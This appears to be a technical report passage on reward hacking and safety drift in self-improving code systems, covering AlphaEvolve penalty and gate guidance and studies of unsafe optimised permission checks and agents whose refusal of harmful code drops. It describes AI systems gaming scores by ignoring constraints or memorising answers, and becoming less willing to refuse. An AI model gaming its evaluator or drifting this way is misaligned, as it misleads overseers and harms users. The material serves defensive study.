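Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide to AlphaEvolve, warns that the system may get a higher score by ignoring a constraint and accepting the penalty. The guide recommends substantially increasing the penalty's weight. But a weight that works at first may fail later, because the search keeps finding programs with higher scores. If a descendant of B scores 105 before the penalty, with the same risk of 0.6, it beats A by 93 to 88 even with w = 20. A wins only if w is above 30.

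**Gates.** Google Cloud suggests that if a larger penalty doesn't work, users tell the model that any solution violating the constraint is invalid regardless of score. It also recommends rejecting programs that use certain Python features, such as `eval`, `exec` and the `os` module, by returning no score. A gate that rejects any program with a risk above 0.2 would remove B and its 105-point descendant, however high they scored. It would also discard whatever made B faster or more accurate, even if a later edit could have removed the flaw. A list of forbidden features is a crude gate, since it rejects harmless uses of `os` and accepts the forgeable log function, which uses nothing on the list.

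**Separate objectives.** A third option, which the guide doesn't discuss, is to keep a program unless another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A and B both stay, but a program with a score of 88 and a risk of 0.3 is dropped because A is better on both. The team doesn't have to choose a weight, and B's useful ideas remain available. But an empty program with a score of 0 and a risk of 0 would also stay, because no other program has a lower risk, so the team still needs a minimum functional score. It also needs another rule to decide whether to run A or B.

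These methods all depend on the evaluator. Google Cloud advises keeping the scoring code where the model can't see it and testing the best-scoring programs on new data. It also treats an evaluation that finishes in microseconds as a likely sign that the program has stored the answer.

The system doesn't have to run the same program it edits. A team can let B become a parent without deploying it, and wait for a descendant that passes the security tests. Some experimental evidence supports separating the two decisions.

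### Failures inherited from earlier generations

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly edited programs that check permissions before acting. The original program, or "founder", was correct but checked permission before every action. One typical optimisation, which passed all the tests, saved money by remembering the answer until the version number of the user's access token changed.

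The researchers then changed the rules so that a user's permission could depend on a grant held by someone else. Cancelling that grant didn't change the token's version number, so the optimised program kept acting after the permission had ended. The founder program still worked correctly because it checked permission every time.

In 22 of 48 runs built with parts of two existing evolution systems, choosing programs by their old scores kept an unsafe program in use even though the run's archive contained a correct alternative. After the researchers reran the current tests on the stored programs and continued the search, no unsafe program remained in use according to the main test suite. On a separate set of tests, however, three of the 48 final programs were unsafe and 43 were fully correct, so updating the scores didn't fix gaps in the tests.

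A separate experiment with 72 runs compared testing the parents with testing the deployed programs. Testing only the parents left unsafe programs in use in 22 runs. Testing only the programs about to run left none according to the main suite and two according to the separate tests, even though some parents were still unsafe. This supports letting a program like B be a parent while a gate controls which programs run.

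Many systems keep running the current program when their gate rejects every proposed replacement, even if the current program has also failed. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each try to repair the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of these 84 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, while returning to the founder made them all safe.

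The founder won't always be a suitable fallback, because a change in the rules can make it unsafe too. A system should return to an earlier version that passes the *current* tests, or stop running if none does.

**Which version to edit.** Three other models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, had produced the 42 failed programs. Zhang and colleagues gave the same models six generations to repair them, starting each edit from either the current version or the founder. Both approaches used the same tests and failure reports. Editing the current version left 14 programs unsafe, and editing the founder left one. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all its programs either way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left far fewer failures, so the choice may matter less for models that are better at repair.

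Every first version in this study was correct, a big advantage that generated code often lacks. If the first version of a log function is forgeable, going back to it restores that vulnerability. A reasonable extension of the result is to edit the most recent version that passes all the current tests, and to use the first version only if it also passes them.

Evolution was still beneficial with these precautions in place. In a larger experiment, programs that went through full testing, or that the system could replace with a tested earlier version, all ended up correct and cost over 43% less to run on average than the founder. That saving doesn't include the cost of testing, which could be greater than the saving if a program runs only a few times.

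### Agents that become less safe as they improve

Security tests also miss changes in what an agent is willing to do. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent, run on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that summarises strategies from past work and reads them before new tasks. The agent collected strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. Before collecting them, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

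The model's parameters hadn't changed, so the drop must have come from the added text. A long prompt about solving coding problems might by itself make a model more likely to comply, regardless of the specific strategies in it. Either way, an agent that stores such strategies would have the same problem in use.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. Refusals or other measures of safety declined in all of them, and the decline was gradual in the runs followed over time. In another experiment, agents that wrote their own tools and reused them on later tasks produced tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. Without a comparable figure for an earlier version of the agents, this result shows that reuse can spread flaws, but not that the agents were getting worse.

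PRECEPT also adds text to an agent's instructions, but it counts insecure working code as a failure and rejects revisions that make things clearly worse. The strategies in Shao and colleagues' experiment came from an agent solving software issues, and nothing in that process checked whether the agent still refused harmful requests. The rewards in SecureCodeRL, SecCoderX and FALCON don't measure refusal either. A correct, secure program that records a former partner's messages would get the highest reward under all three. A team that lets an agent learn from its work should therefore test the agent on a fixed set of harmful requests after every update, and undo the update if the agent starts accepting requests it used to refuse.
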